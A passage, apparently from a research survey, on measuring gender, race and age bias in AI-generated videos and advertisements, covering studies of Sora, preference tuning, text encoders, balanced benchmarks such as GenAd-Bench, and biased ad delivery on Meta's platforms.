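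| Speaking time | man only |
| Role | woman cleans, man explains |

Measuring speaking time requires the soundtrack. Identifying a person's role requires several frames in order, because someone who holds a mop in one frame may be using it or handing it to another person. The main audits of generated video mostly count who appears, and do not measure screen time or speaking time.

### From frames to one label

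In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took 16 frames from each video and had three multimodal models label the main person's gender and ethnicity in every frame. They took each model's most frequent label for the video, then combined the three models' labels. They used three models because a single model often gave unstable answers or described people wrongly. In a check of 400 videos, the combined label matched the majority label from three human annotators 99.0% of the time for gender and 83.3% for ethnicity.

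In *FAIRT2V*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash all the frames of a video together and asked whether the video contained a female, a male, both or someone the model could not classify. They counted "both" once for each gender. If every advertisement in a campaign followed the kitchen example, a majority vote would report 100% women, while this method would report an even split between women and men.

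To measure screen time per person, software must also recognise the same person across frames, even after a cut. This is harder in generated video because a character's appearance can change between shots. In one draft that *Co-Director* reproduces, the heroine is a young brunette in the opening shot and an older woman with grey hair in the last two. Gemini detected the change when reviewing the pictures, and the system replaced them. If an age estimator had put the two women at 30 and 60, the average of 45 would have been wrong for both, so auditors should report the range of estimates within a video as well as the average.

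### Early tests of Sora

Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of OpenAI's video generator Sora in *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models*. They gave it 12 short prompts, such as "A CEO working" and "An attractive person", ten times each. Every muscular person was a man, and every nurse and secretary was a woman. The word "ugly" produced a balanced mix of men and women.

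When the researchers added "It could be male or female" to the CEO prompt, all ten CEOs were still men. A man satisfies that instruction, and Sora generated each video independently, so it could not adjust one video to balance the others. Ten out of ten is compatible with a true share of men as low as 69%. The study is good evidence of a strong tilt for a few words, but its sample is too small to measure the size of that tilt precisely.

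Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, used a larger set of 3,660 five-second videos. Their method, the Video Embedding Association Test (VEAT), doesn't label anyone. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a picture, and similar pictures have similar lists. The team used the model CLIP to compute an embedding for a frame every quarter of a second, then averaged each video's 20 embeddings into one.

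The test compares a video E with two sets of videos, A and B. It uses cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

s(E, A, B) = average similarity of E to A − average similarity of E to B

For two groups of videos, X and Y, the effect size is:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s across X and Y

Suppose X contains women's faces, Y men's faces, A pleasant videos and B unpleasant ones. If s averages 0.03 for the women and 0.02 for the men, with a standard deviation of 0.01, then d = 1. By convention, a d above 0.8 is a large effect. Each set had 30 videos, prompted with words such as "love" and "peace" for the pleasant set and "murder" and "filth" for the unpleasant one.

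In a check comparison, flowers came out as more pleasant than insects (d = 1.54). White people came out as more pleasant than Black people (1.13), and women as more pleasant than men (1.07). The racial gap was larger among men (1.41). Black women came out as slightly more pleasant than White women (0.24), but this difference was not statistically significant.

These results are hard to interpret because Sora also made the pleasant and unpleasant videos. If its videos of "love" mostly show women, women's faces will resemble them for that reason alone. CLIP's own associations can also affect the similarities.

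### Occupations, awards and a doctor's white coat

Sun and colleagues measured whether the videos for each of 17 occupations were closer to men's or women's faces, and to White or Black people's faces. The gender effect sizes correlated at 0.93 with men's share of the US workforce in each occupation, and the race effect sizes at 0.83 with White people's share. A high correlation doesn't mean the generator shows the real proportions. Even the videos for the five occupations chosen as stereotypically Black were closer to White people's faces on average (d = 0.27).

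The correlation for race was 0.99 across seven awards, but it depends heavily on the Nobel Peace Prize, where 10.8% of winners are Black. The share for each of the other six awards is between 0% and 3.3%.

VEAT almost missed one of the strongest imbalances. Human annotators saw men in more than 27 of the 30 doctor videos, yet the gender effect size was −0.04, practically zero. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' clothing, which affected the embeddings but was unrelated to gender. When they compared the videos with male and female doctors instead of ordinary men and women, the effect size rose above 0.8. For measuring who appears, a simple count was easier to understand and more accurate.

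The team then added a sentence asking Sora to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. Effect sizes moved towards women and Black people in almost every case. This brought occupations associated with men and White people closer to zero, but moved nurses and primary-school teachers, who already leaned female, further from zero. The effect size for the Peace Prize went from −0.10 to between −0.23 and −0.26, where negative values mean closer to women.

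Videos of janitors and postal workers went from leaning White to leaning Black. Sun and colleagues count this as making bias worse because the videos now fit the stereotype. If the goal is equal similarity to both groups, we would also need to know whether the new scores are further from zero than the old ones. The instruction shifted the results in the same direction regardless of an occupation's initial lean, so an advertiser who adds it to every prompt should check the results for each kind of scene.

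### Sound and story in newer generators

Both studies used the original Sora, and evidence on newer video generators is thinner. *VABench* (2025), a benchmark for video with sound, found in a manual inspection that Google's Veo 3 mostly showed people with Caucasian features and ByteDance's Seedance mostly people who looked Asian. The benchmark's creators suspect that this reflects where the training data came from. However, most of the Chinese image generators audited in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* overrepresented White people when the prompts were in English, which is a reason for caution about that explanation.

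Park and colleagues, who compared photos, storyboards and comics, also made 24 videos with Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1. The videos covered three situations with two people, where one of them fails, needs help or has the creative idea. In line with stereotypes, the videos often showed the truck driver as incompetent and the younger person as creative. But when a blind person and a nurse appeared together, the nurse was often the one who depended on others.

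Even there, the nurse typically relied on a supervisor at work, while the blind person needed help making coffee or walking down the street. In one Veo 3.1 video, canned laughter followed the truck driver's failure. An auditor who looked only at frames would have missed the laughter. The study's 24 videos show that such things happen, but they are too few to estimate how often.

Labelling speakers' gender automatically can also introduce errors, because a model may judge by what is said rather than by the voice. *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) tested audio language models on synthetic voices reading passages in three languages. The models misjudged the speaker's gender in 2% of cases when the content fitted the stereotype of that gender, and in 90% when it clashed. Such a model might label a man talking about nappies as female, and the audit would then wrongly count him as a woman presenting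 baby products. Human listeners could check the labels by hearing the voices without recognisable words.

### Everyday actions before and after preference tuning

An audit can show that a generator mostly depicts men and still leave the cause unknown. Cai and colleagues looked for a cause in preference tuning, in which developers adjust a generator to score higher with a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures.

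The VideoBiasEval test uses 42 everyday actions, such as baking, fishing and sweeping. For each action, one prompt describes "a person" and seven others add an ethnicity, as in "an East Asian person". None of the prompts mentions gender. With ten videos per prompt, each generator made 420 videos from prompts without an ethnicity and 2,940 from prompts with one.

The researchers tuned one generator, VCM-VC2, separately with three reward models. The table gives men's share for the prompts that state an ethnicity, and White people's share for those that don't:

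| Generator | Men | White people | Ethnic groups that appeared (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCM-VC2 before tuning | 90% | 89% | 4 |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 96% | 87% | 2 |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 61% | 93% | 2 |
| Tuned with PickScore | 69% | 88% | 5 |

The percentages come from converting the published scores. The gender score is the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total, so 0.80 means 90% men. The ethnicity score is the parity gap. Cai and colleagues define the equal share it uses as one seventh, but the published figures are consistent only if the equal share is based on the groups that appeared, making it one half when only two did.

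This changes the finding about tuning with HPSv2.1. According to the published scores, tuning reduced the overrepresentation of White people from 0.64 to 0.43, but their share rose from 89% to 93%, and Black and East Asian people disappeared from the videos of unspecified people.

The gender results are better evidence that tuning matters, since the team started from the same generator each time. The team also tested the reward models on pictures of men and women doing the same things. HPSv2.0 scored the men 0.60 standard deviations higher, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored the women about 0.1 higher. The share of men rose after tuning with HPSv2.0 and fell after tuning with the other two.

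However, the strength of a reward model's preference is a poor guide to its effect. The team built another reward model that favoured women by 0.74 standard deviations, over seven times as much as HPSv2.1. Tuning with it reduced the share of men to 65%, a smaller change than with HPSv2.1. T2V-Turbo, an existing generator tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other reward models, even had a higher share of men (92%) than the generator it was built from (88%).

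The link to the people who chose the pictures is also uncertain. In the data behind HPSv2.0, they preferred men for 18 of 26 actions. In the data behind PickScore, they preferred women for 11 of 18 actions, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven almost half the time.

Cai and colleagues also measured how stable the labels were within a video. Before tuning, 88.5% of videos had the same gender label in all 16 frames. After tuning with HPSv2.0, 98.3% did. They conclude that tuning makes biased portrayals more persistent. Sharper faces could also explain the increase, because a judge's label may change when a face is blurred, even if the person stays the same.

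Tuning cannot explain where the original imbalance came from, since VCM-VC2 showed 90% men before it began.

### Does the skew start in the text encoder?

Zhong and colleagues looked at an earlier stage. A generator's text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which then guide every step of noise removal. The team compared how CLIP, one of the two text encoders in the video generator Open-Sora, represents a neutral prompt and two versions that state a gender:

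bias index = similarity(CEO, male CEO) − similarity(CEO, female CEO)

A positive value means that the encoder places the neutral CEO closer to the male one. The researchers combined these comparisons into a gender score for 16 occupations, then generated 100 videos for each of four of them. In the videos, CEOs and doctors were mostly men, and nurses and teachers were mostly women, as the scores predicted. This is a weak test because anyone who knew the stereotypes would have made the same four predictions.

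Their second experiment is more informative. FairT2V replaces the neutral prompt's representation with a blend of the male and female versions during the early steps, when the person's identity forms, and then switches back. The generator itself stays unchanged. The fairness score that Zhong and colleagues report is 0 for equal numbers and 0.216 when only one gender appears. Converted into percentages, the results from human labels are:

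| Occupation | More common gender, before | More common gender, after |
|---|---|---|
| CEO | 100% | 78% |
| Doctor | 96% | 68% |
| Nurse | 99% | 71% |
| Teacher | 63% | 62% |

The correction clearly helped where the imbalance was large. For teachers, the automatic labels showed a rise from 62% to 70%, but with 60 videos per occupation, that could be due to chance. Adding "male person" or "female person" to the prompt at random gave almost equal numbers of men and women in all four occupations, but somewhat reduced video quality.

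Zhong and colleagues conclude that the text encoder is the primary source of the bias. The experiment shows only that changing the encoder's output changes who appears. Writing "female CEO" does too, but that doesn't show that the missing word caused the original imbalance. The rest of the generator also learned what a CEO looks like from captioned videos, so it could still produce a man even if CLIP placed the neutral prompt exactly halfway between the two genders.

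Correcting the second encoder, T5, also changes the result. The average score for CEOs and doctors was 0.121 without any correction, 0.025 when the team corrected only CLIP, and 0.122 when they corrected both encoders. The team interprets the last result as overcorrection, which would mean the videos had swung from mostly men to mostly women. The score can't confirm this because it doesn't show which gender is overrepresented.

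### What the script decides

In a production pipeline, much of the casting can happen before the video generator starts. Co-Director's Gemini model writes a storyline from the brief, the image model Nano Banana Pro draws the characters and the first frame of each shot, and Veo 3.1 animates those frames. Gemini's storyline made the golf caddie in Panama City Latina, and her face was already in the picture that Veo received, so Veo could affect how she moved but had little influence on how she was cast.

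The script also shapes portrayal. *Co-Director* includes three sets of instructions that its system wrote to advertise the same family car in Osaka. One describes a fast, bright video of women on a carpool run in smart casual clothes. Another describes slow camera work, deep shadows and women with "elegant, stoic expressions". If an audit found that women smiled less than men in the finished advertisements, the reason could be that the system used the second style more often for women. A separate speech model adds the voice-over, so the speaker's gender can depend on another decision.

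### Comparisons that can locate the source

Suppose a pipeline makes 100 advertisements from briefs that don't state a gender, and about 94 show a woman. The language model may have written "she" in 94 scripts. Or it may have left gender open, and the generator showed a woman 94 times. Or the generator may have been equally likely to show a woman or a man, but made four versions of each advertisement, and a judge picked one with a woman whenever there was one. At least one of the four versions would show a woman about 94% of the time (15 in 16). The finished videos would show the same imbalance in all three cases.

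To tell these apart, an auditor needs access to the pipeline's intermediate results or has to change one part at a time:

| Possible source | Comparison | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Script | same brief with and without the language model's script | generator and selection |
| Text encoder | original and edited representation of the prompt | prompt and rest of the generator |
| Preference tuning | generator before and after tuning | prompts and labelling |
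| Selection | all versions and the published one | scripts and generator |

*The Face of Persuasion* already made the script comparison for still advertisements by running AuraFlow with and without Llama 3's descriptions. GenAd-Bench made a similar comparison for video, testing plain Veo 3.1 against AniMaker and MovieAgent. This does not isolate the script's effect, because those two systems also added agents, and the published results are scores rather than counts of who appeared.

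Reading the scripts is the easiest test because it doesn't require generating any videos. If 94 of 100 scripts specify a woman, the auditor has found a source of the gender bias.

Changing one part at a time can still mislead when two parts have the same bias. Suppose a language model specifies a woman in 40 of 100 scripts and a man in 10, and leaves gender open in the other 50. The generator follows the scripts, but shows a woman in 80% of the open cases. These are the numbers of women in the finished videos, with and without the scripts, and with a balanced generator for comparison:

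| | Biased generator | Balanced generator |
|---|---|---|
| With scripts | 80 | 65 |
| Without scripts | 80 | 50 |

An auditor who only removed the scripts would see no change and conclude that they were harmless. But if a company balanced its generator and kept the scripts, women would appear in 65% of its advertisements instead of 50%.

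## What can balanced prompts reveal about a generator, and what can they not?

*Co-Director*, a paper from Google, states that gender bias in GenAd-Bench "is neutralized at the product level", because the two prompts for each product have audiences of opposite genders. One of its chart captions describes this balance as a way "to neutralize latent generation biases". The balance does keep the test set from favouring either gender, but it does not change how the generator depicts people.

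### What opposite audiences achieve

Suppose a test set asks for 100 handbag advertisements aimed at women and 100 drill advertisements aimed at men. A generator that ignores the stated gender and always shows women with handbags and men with drills would match every prompt, even though the set is balanced by gender overall. If the set also asked for 100 handbag advertisements aimed at men and 100 drill advertisements aimed at women, the same generator would match only half the prompts. GenAd-Bench can detect such a generator because it inverts the audience of each product.

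The table shows how often, in per cent, four imaginary generators would depict the requested gender. These figures hold if the person on screen should resemble the audience and half of the stereotypical audiences are women.

| Generator | Stereotypical prompts only | Both prompts per product | Women / men | Stereotypical / unconventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the prompt | 100 | 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
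| Always shows a woman | 50 | 50 | 100 / 0 | 50 / 50 |
| Goes by the product | 100 | 50 | 50 / 50 | 100 / 0 |
| Picks a gender at random | 50 | 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |

On the full set, the last three generators all score 50%, although only two of them are biased. Comparing the scores for women and men reveals the generator that always shows a woman. It doesn't reveal the one that chooses the gender stereotypically associated with the product, because that generator gets men with handbags wrong as often as women with drills. To detect that bias, a researcher has to compare stereotypical prompts with unconventional ones. The inverted pairs make both comparisons possible, but a single average over all the prompts hides both differences.

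### Two generators with the same average

Real generators are rarely this extreme. Consider generator A, which complies with 95% of stereotypical prompts and 65% of unconventional ones, and generator B, which complies with 80% of both:

| | Stereotypical | Unconventional | Balanced average | If 90% of briefs are stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 95% | 65% | 80% | 92% |
| Generator B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

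Generators A and B score the same on the balanced benchmark. If nine in ten advertising briefs are stereotypical, A is much better for advertisers as a whole, because it gets 80 out of 1,000 briefs wrong and B gets 200 wrong. But for an advertiser who wants to sell handbags to men, A fails 35% of the time and B fails 20%. A also fails unconventional audiences seven times as often as stereotypical ones, while B fails both equally often.

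B's unreliability could be mistaken for fairness. Advertisers asked for the stereotypical gender in 900 of 1,000 advertisements. If every failure shows the opposite gender, A's advertisements contain 890 people of the stereotypical gender and B's contain 740. An auditor who counted only the people in the finished advertisements would praise B for breaking with stereotypes, when B had shown the wrong gender for a fifth of its prompts.

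### The missing breakdown

The average Demographic Alignment scores in *Co-Director* pool all the prompts, so they can't show whether a generator does worse on unconventional scenarios than on stereotypical ones. The paper describes the paired scenarios as a test of "exposure to ingrained biases", but it doesn't compare the two halves of a pair. A reader would need the share of videos with the right gender, given separately for women and men in each type of scenario. The same breakdown for apparent age would show whether results are worse for older audiences.

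Outsiders could not produce this breakdown in June 2026 because the *Co-Director* data were still unpublished. It should be easy once the prompts are released, since each example published so far is labeled with a type of audience. A researcher could run the prompts through any generator and label the people in the output, without needing Google's own videos.

The validation half contains 100 stereotypical and 100 unconventional prompts. With one video per prompt, a gap of 30 points like generator A's would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the researcher would detect it. A gap of five points would be too small to distinguish from chance. If nobody has tuned the generator on these prompts, the researcher could use all 400, which narrows the margin to about seven points.

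The researcher should also check how many of the stereotypical audiences are women. The paper's prompts and storylines show the stereotypical audience's gender for seven products, and it is female for five. Seven hand-picked examples are weak evidence, and chance alone would often produce such a split. If the full split were 130 women to 70 men, as in the earlier example, generator A would appear to do better with women, complying with 84.5% of prompts for women and 75.5% of prompts for men.

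### Questions a balanced set can and cannot answer

A balanced set is well suited to finding interactions, which are cases where two attributes together have an effect that neither has alone. If a generator complies with 95% of prompts for young men, 95% for young women, 90% for older men and 60% for older women, compliance is 5 points lower for older men than for young men, but 35 points lower for older women than for young women. The interaction is the difference, 30 points. The concentration of failures among older women can't be seen from the separate averages for gender (92.5% for men and 77.5% for women) and age (95% for young people and 75% for older people). Finding an interaction requires enough prompts for each combination of attributes, and GenAd-Bench has enough for only some combinations.

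| Question | What a balanced set contributes | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the generator fail some groups more often? | compliance for each group | reliable labels |
| Does it give groups different roles, clothes or settings? | matched pairs, if nothing else differs | labels for those features |
| Is the problem worse for a combination, such as older women? | compliance for each combination | many prompts per combination |
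| Whom does it show if the prompt leaves the choice open? | nothing | open prompts |
| How often do advertisers run into the problem? | rates for each kind of brief | the mix of real briefs |
| Which part of the system causes it? | a fixed set of inputs | versions with one part changed |

The largest gap in balanced prompts is that they don't show whom a generator depicts by default. In Balestri's audit, one generator mostly drew "a human being" as a man and the other as a woman. If both produced the gender named in every prompt, they would get the same perfect score on a balanced set, even though an advertiser who left gender open would get mostly men from one and mostly women from the other.

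A balanced set of prompts also cannot show why a generator fails. Generator A's failures could come from the training pictures, from preference tuning or from a language model that rewrites "male handbag buyer" into something vaguer, and each of these would produce the same pattern of failures.

### When a pair changes more than the person

GenAd-Bench's pairs often change the setting as well as the gender, but two extra prompts per product could separate the two effects. Suppose a dog-food advertisement scores 90 for a woman at home and 70 for a man at a police station:

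| | At home | At a police station |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 90 | ? |
| Man | ? | 70 |

If the man at home scores 90 and the woman at the station 70, the generator does worse with the station setting. If those scores are reversed, it does worse with men. Testing both genders in both settings for all 200 products would require 800 prompts, which could still be split evenly between stereotypical and unconventional scenarios.

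### Choosing the best of several versions

Making several versions of an advertisement and publishing only one can hide a generator's gap. If generator A makes four versions of every advertisement, the chance that all four fail is 0.05⁴ for a stereotypical prompt and 0.35⁴ for an unconventional one. If a judge then picks a compliant version whenever there is one, compliance rises to almost exactly 100% and 98.5% respectively, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 1.5.

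That is a real improvement for the advertiser, but it shows little about the generator. An advertiser who makes only one version still faces the full gap. Even one who stops at the first good version needs an average of 1.54 attempts for an unconventional audience, 46% more than the 1.05 needed for a stereotypical one.

The gap shrinks only if the judge's choice depends on who appears. A judge that chose by lighting alone would leave it at 30 points. The judge that picks Co-Director's final video scores coherence, visual quality, engagement, adherence to the prompt, and logical and physical consistency, each out of 20. Part of the adherence score covers how well the video fits the audience's place and situation, but the instructions for that part don't mention the person's age or gender.

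Co-Director's reviews of its storyline and still images also raise the score. In tests of the system's components, removing both reviews lowered Demographic Alignment from 88.6 to 78.6. Because of these reviews and the selection among four versions, the benchmark result measures the whole pipeline. To learn about the generator itself, a researcher has to save and label the rejected versions too.

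### Tuning to a public test

Developers can tune their systems to a benchmark once it is public. For example, a developer could tune generator A to the 200 unconventional prompts in GenAd-Bench, raising its compliance on them from 65% to 95%, while its compliance on new unconventional prompts rose only to 68%. The benchmark would then show no gap between conventional and unconventional prompts, but advertisers writing new prompts would still face a gap of 27 points. GenAd-Bench's separate validation half guards against this in Google's own experiments, but not in later work once both halves are public.

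Newer advertising benchmarks try to avoid products that models may have seen in training. Yang and colleagues drew their 220 cases from products absent from the training data they built alongside the benchmark. AdCreation-Bench, introduced by Li and colleagues in *AdProducer* (2026), includes 122 products that went on sale between July and October 2026, after the tested models' training data ended. An auditor of stereotypes could write new pairs for newly launched products each year and keep them private until the test is over.

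### Why real briefs alone would be worse

Despite these weaknesses, a balanced set measures how a generator handles unconventional briefs more precisely than a random sample of the same number of real advertiser requests. If 10% of briefs are unconventional, a random sample of 400 contains about 40 of them, compared with 200 in a balanced set. The margin of error on generator A's 65% would then be about 15 percentage points instead of 7. Collecting 200 unconventional briefs at random would take a sample of about 2,000.

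Rare groups would also hardly affect the result. If older women made up 1.2% of the women in briefs, as they did in CreativeX's sample, a generator that failed every request for an older woman would lose only about one percentage point on briefs for women. Advertisers who need images of older women would therefore learn little from the score.

A fixed balanced set also makes results comparable over time. If the share of stereotypical briefs fell from 90% to 80%, generator A's score on a random sample would drop from 92% to 89% without any change in the generator. With separate rates from a balanced set, anyone can calculate the result for any mix:

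expected compliance = q × stereotypical rate + (1 − q) × unconventional rate

Here q is the share of briefs that are stereotypical. A company that sells power tools to women can use its own q, which it could not do with a single score calculated from someone else's briefs. The calculation assumes that the benchmark's prompts resemble the company's briefs within each type, and testing that assumption requires real briefs.

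### Who sees the finished advertisement

Even a perfectly balanced set of advertisements may not reach viewers in balance. Online platforms hold an automatic auction each time they have space to show someone an advertisement. On Facebook, each one competes with a "total value":

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is a machine-learning prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The ad's image can influence that prediction. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) found that a bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was 91% male and a cosmetics ad reached one that was 5% male, although both targeted the same people. The image accounted for most of the difference.

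Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, tested whether the person in the picture has such an effect. They bought 100 stock photographs, balanced across five age groups, two genders and two races (Black and white), and placed them in otherwise identical Facebook advertisements for a career guide. The advertisements ran at the same time with equal budgets and targeted equal numbers of Black and white voters and of men and women within each age group.

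Facebook reports viewers' age, gender and location but not their race. The researchers therefore used public voter records, in which people state their own race, to target each advertisement at white voters in Florida and Black voters in North Carolina. They then counted a view in Florida as a view by a white person. They also ran a second copy of each advertisement with the two groups' states swapped, to cancel out differences between the states.

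The audience was 73.8% Black for pictures of Black people and 56.3% Black for pictures of white people. Pictures of children went mostly to women (59.4%), pictures of teenage girls went mostly to men (56.6%), and men over 55 received a disproportionate number of pictures of younger women. Older faces tended to reach older users. Pictures of women in general did not reach more women than pictures of men did, except when the researchers limited the audience to people aged 45 or younger.

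Stock photographs also differ in clothing, lighting and background, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test with synthetic faces. They used StyleGAN 2, an older image generator, to change the apparent age, gender or race of the same invented person while keeping the rest of the picture similar. The audience was 81% Black for pictures of Black adults and 50% Black for pictures of white adults. The method isolated race better than gender, because making a face more feminine also tended to broaden its smile.

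Those two percentages imply that viewers can see very different versions of one balanced campaign. If a company runs equal numbers of both pictures and each receives the same number of views, a Black person appears in about 62% of the pictures that Black users see and about 28% of those that white users see, while an audit of the company's files would find 50%.

The effect was smaller in advertisements for real jobs, where the occupation also influences delivery. Across 11 jobs, showing a Black person instead of a white one raised the Black share of the audience by an average of 10.5 percentage points. For a job in the lumber industry, the Black share was 55% with a Black man in the picture and 28% with a white man. The person's gender had no significant effect on the share of women who saw the job advertisements.

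### Budgets and newer evidence

Platforms also decide how often each version runs. Sehgal and Svirsky (2024), in *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising*, advertised wedding photographers on Instagram with pictures of lighter- and darker-skinned people. When both kinds shared a budget, Meta's optimisation tool spent about 64% of it on pictures of lighter-skinned people. If every view cost the same, a campaign with equal numbers of each would show lighter-skinned people in nearly two-thirds of its views.

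The tool favours pictures that get more engagement, and viewers' reactions differed in the main experiment. About 18% of viewers liked the pictures that showed the whole scene, whether the people in them had lighter or darker skin. In close-ups, where skin tone was more prominent, the rate rose to 30.8% for lighter skin and 24.1% for darker skin. This difference could reflect prejudice among viewers, but it could also reflect who saw the pictures, because Meta chose a different audience for each version. Women made up 84.4% of those who saw the full pictures of lighter-skinned people but only 39.2% of those who saw the close-ups. Adjusting for viewers' age and gender reduced the disadvantage for darker skin in close-ups only from 6.4 to 5.6 percentage points, but the researchers could not adjust for traits that Meta doesn't report.

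After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta introduced a system that reduces uneven delivery. It compares the gender and estimated race of the people who see an advertisement with those of everyone eligible to see it, using the same formula, total variation distance, as for the bicycle colours. If the difference is too large, the system changes the bids. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of identical campaigns with and without the system. It made delivery more even but raised the advertiser's cost per person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people.

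The system covers only advertisements for housing, employment and credit. Delivery of job advertisements may have become more even since Kaplan and colleagues tested it, but the system doesn't apply to advertisements for products such as a floor cleaner or a handbag. It also doesn't correct for age. All of these experiments ran on Meta's platforms, and none used pictures from a current generator, so the size of the effect for today's generated advertisements is unknown.

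### A test that combines three kinds of prompt

An auditor can cover most of the gaps by combining open prompts, matched prompts and real briefs, and reporting the results separately. For images, a plan of about 5,000 pictures could look like this:

| Part | Prompts | Pictures per prompt | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompts | 160 different scenes and wordings | 10 | default depiction |
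| Matched prompts | 60 products in 8 versions each | 4 | compliance and portrayal differences |
| Real briefs | 500 recent briefs | 3 | what advertisers actually receive |

The open prompts can follow the message-based ones in *The Face of Persuasion*, but with messages from recent advertisements.

The eight matched versions of each product combine two genders, two exact ages (such as 35 and 70) and two settings, one typical for the product and one unusual. Because every combination appears equally often, the auditor can separate the effect of the person from that of the surroundings. Testing for regional bias requires separate prompts that change only the city, and judges who live in each city.

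Real briefs are the hardest part to obtain, because platforms such as Google have them and outside auditors usually don't. Public benchmarks built on real products are only a partial substitute. Yang and colleagues started with 350 randomly chosen products, removed unsuitable ones and kept at most one from each narrow category, so a rare type of product counts as much as a popular one. The 305 briefs in AdCreation-Bench are deliberately weighted towards recent and obscure products. Both sets are useful for testing generators on real products, but neither shows how often advertisers ask for a woman, a man or nobody in particular.

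That mix can matter more than compliance. Suppose advertisers submit 1,000 briefs for floor cleaners, and 600 of them leave gender open. Generators A and B comply with specified prompts as before, but A shows a woman in 92% of the open cases and B in 60%:

| Brief | Number | Women shown by A | Women shown by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves gender open | 600 | 552 | 360 |
| Asks for a woman | 360 | 342 | 288 |
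| Asks for a man | 40 | 14 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 908 | 656 |

Both generators score 80% on the balanced benchmark, but in use, women would do 91% of the cleaning in A's advertisements and 66% in B's. About three-quarters of this difference comes from briefs that don't specify gender, which a balanced set doesn't contain.

The auditor should label every version that a pipeline makes, as well as the one it selects, and publish the labels for each picture so that others can calculate their own breakdowns. An advertiser can then test how a platform delivers the versions. Giving each version its own budget, as Kaplan and colleagues did, prevents the platform from moving money towards versions that show one kind of person, although it can still choose different viewers for each. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) compares advertisements for the same schools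 with neutral pictures and with realistic ones. A company could similarly compare a plain product photograph with a generated scene to see how much the people in the scene change the audience.

If auditors have to guess viewers' race from names or addresses, they need to correct the result for wrong guesses. In an example from *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024), 14.4% of the people sampled as members of one group belong to the other. Such errors mix the two audiences and can make uneven delivery look more even than it is.
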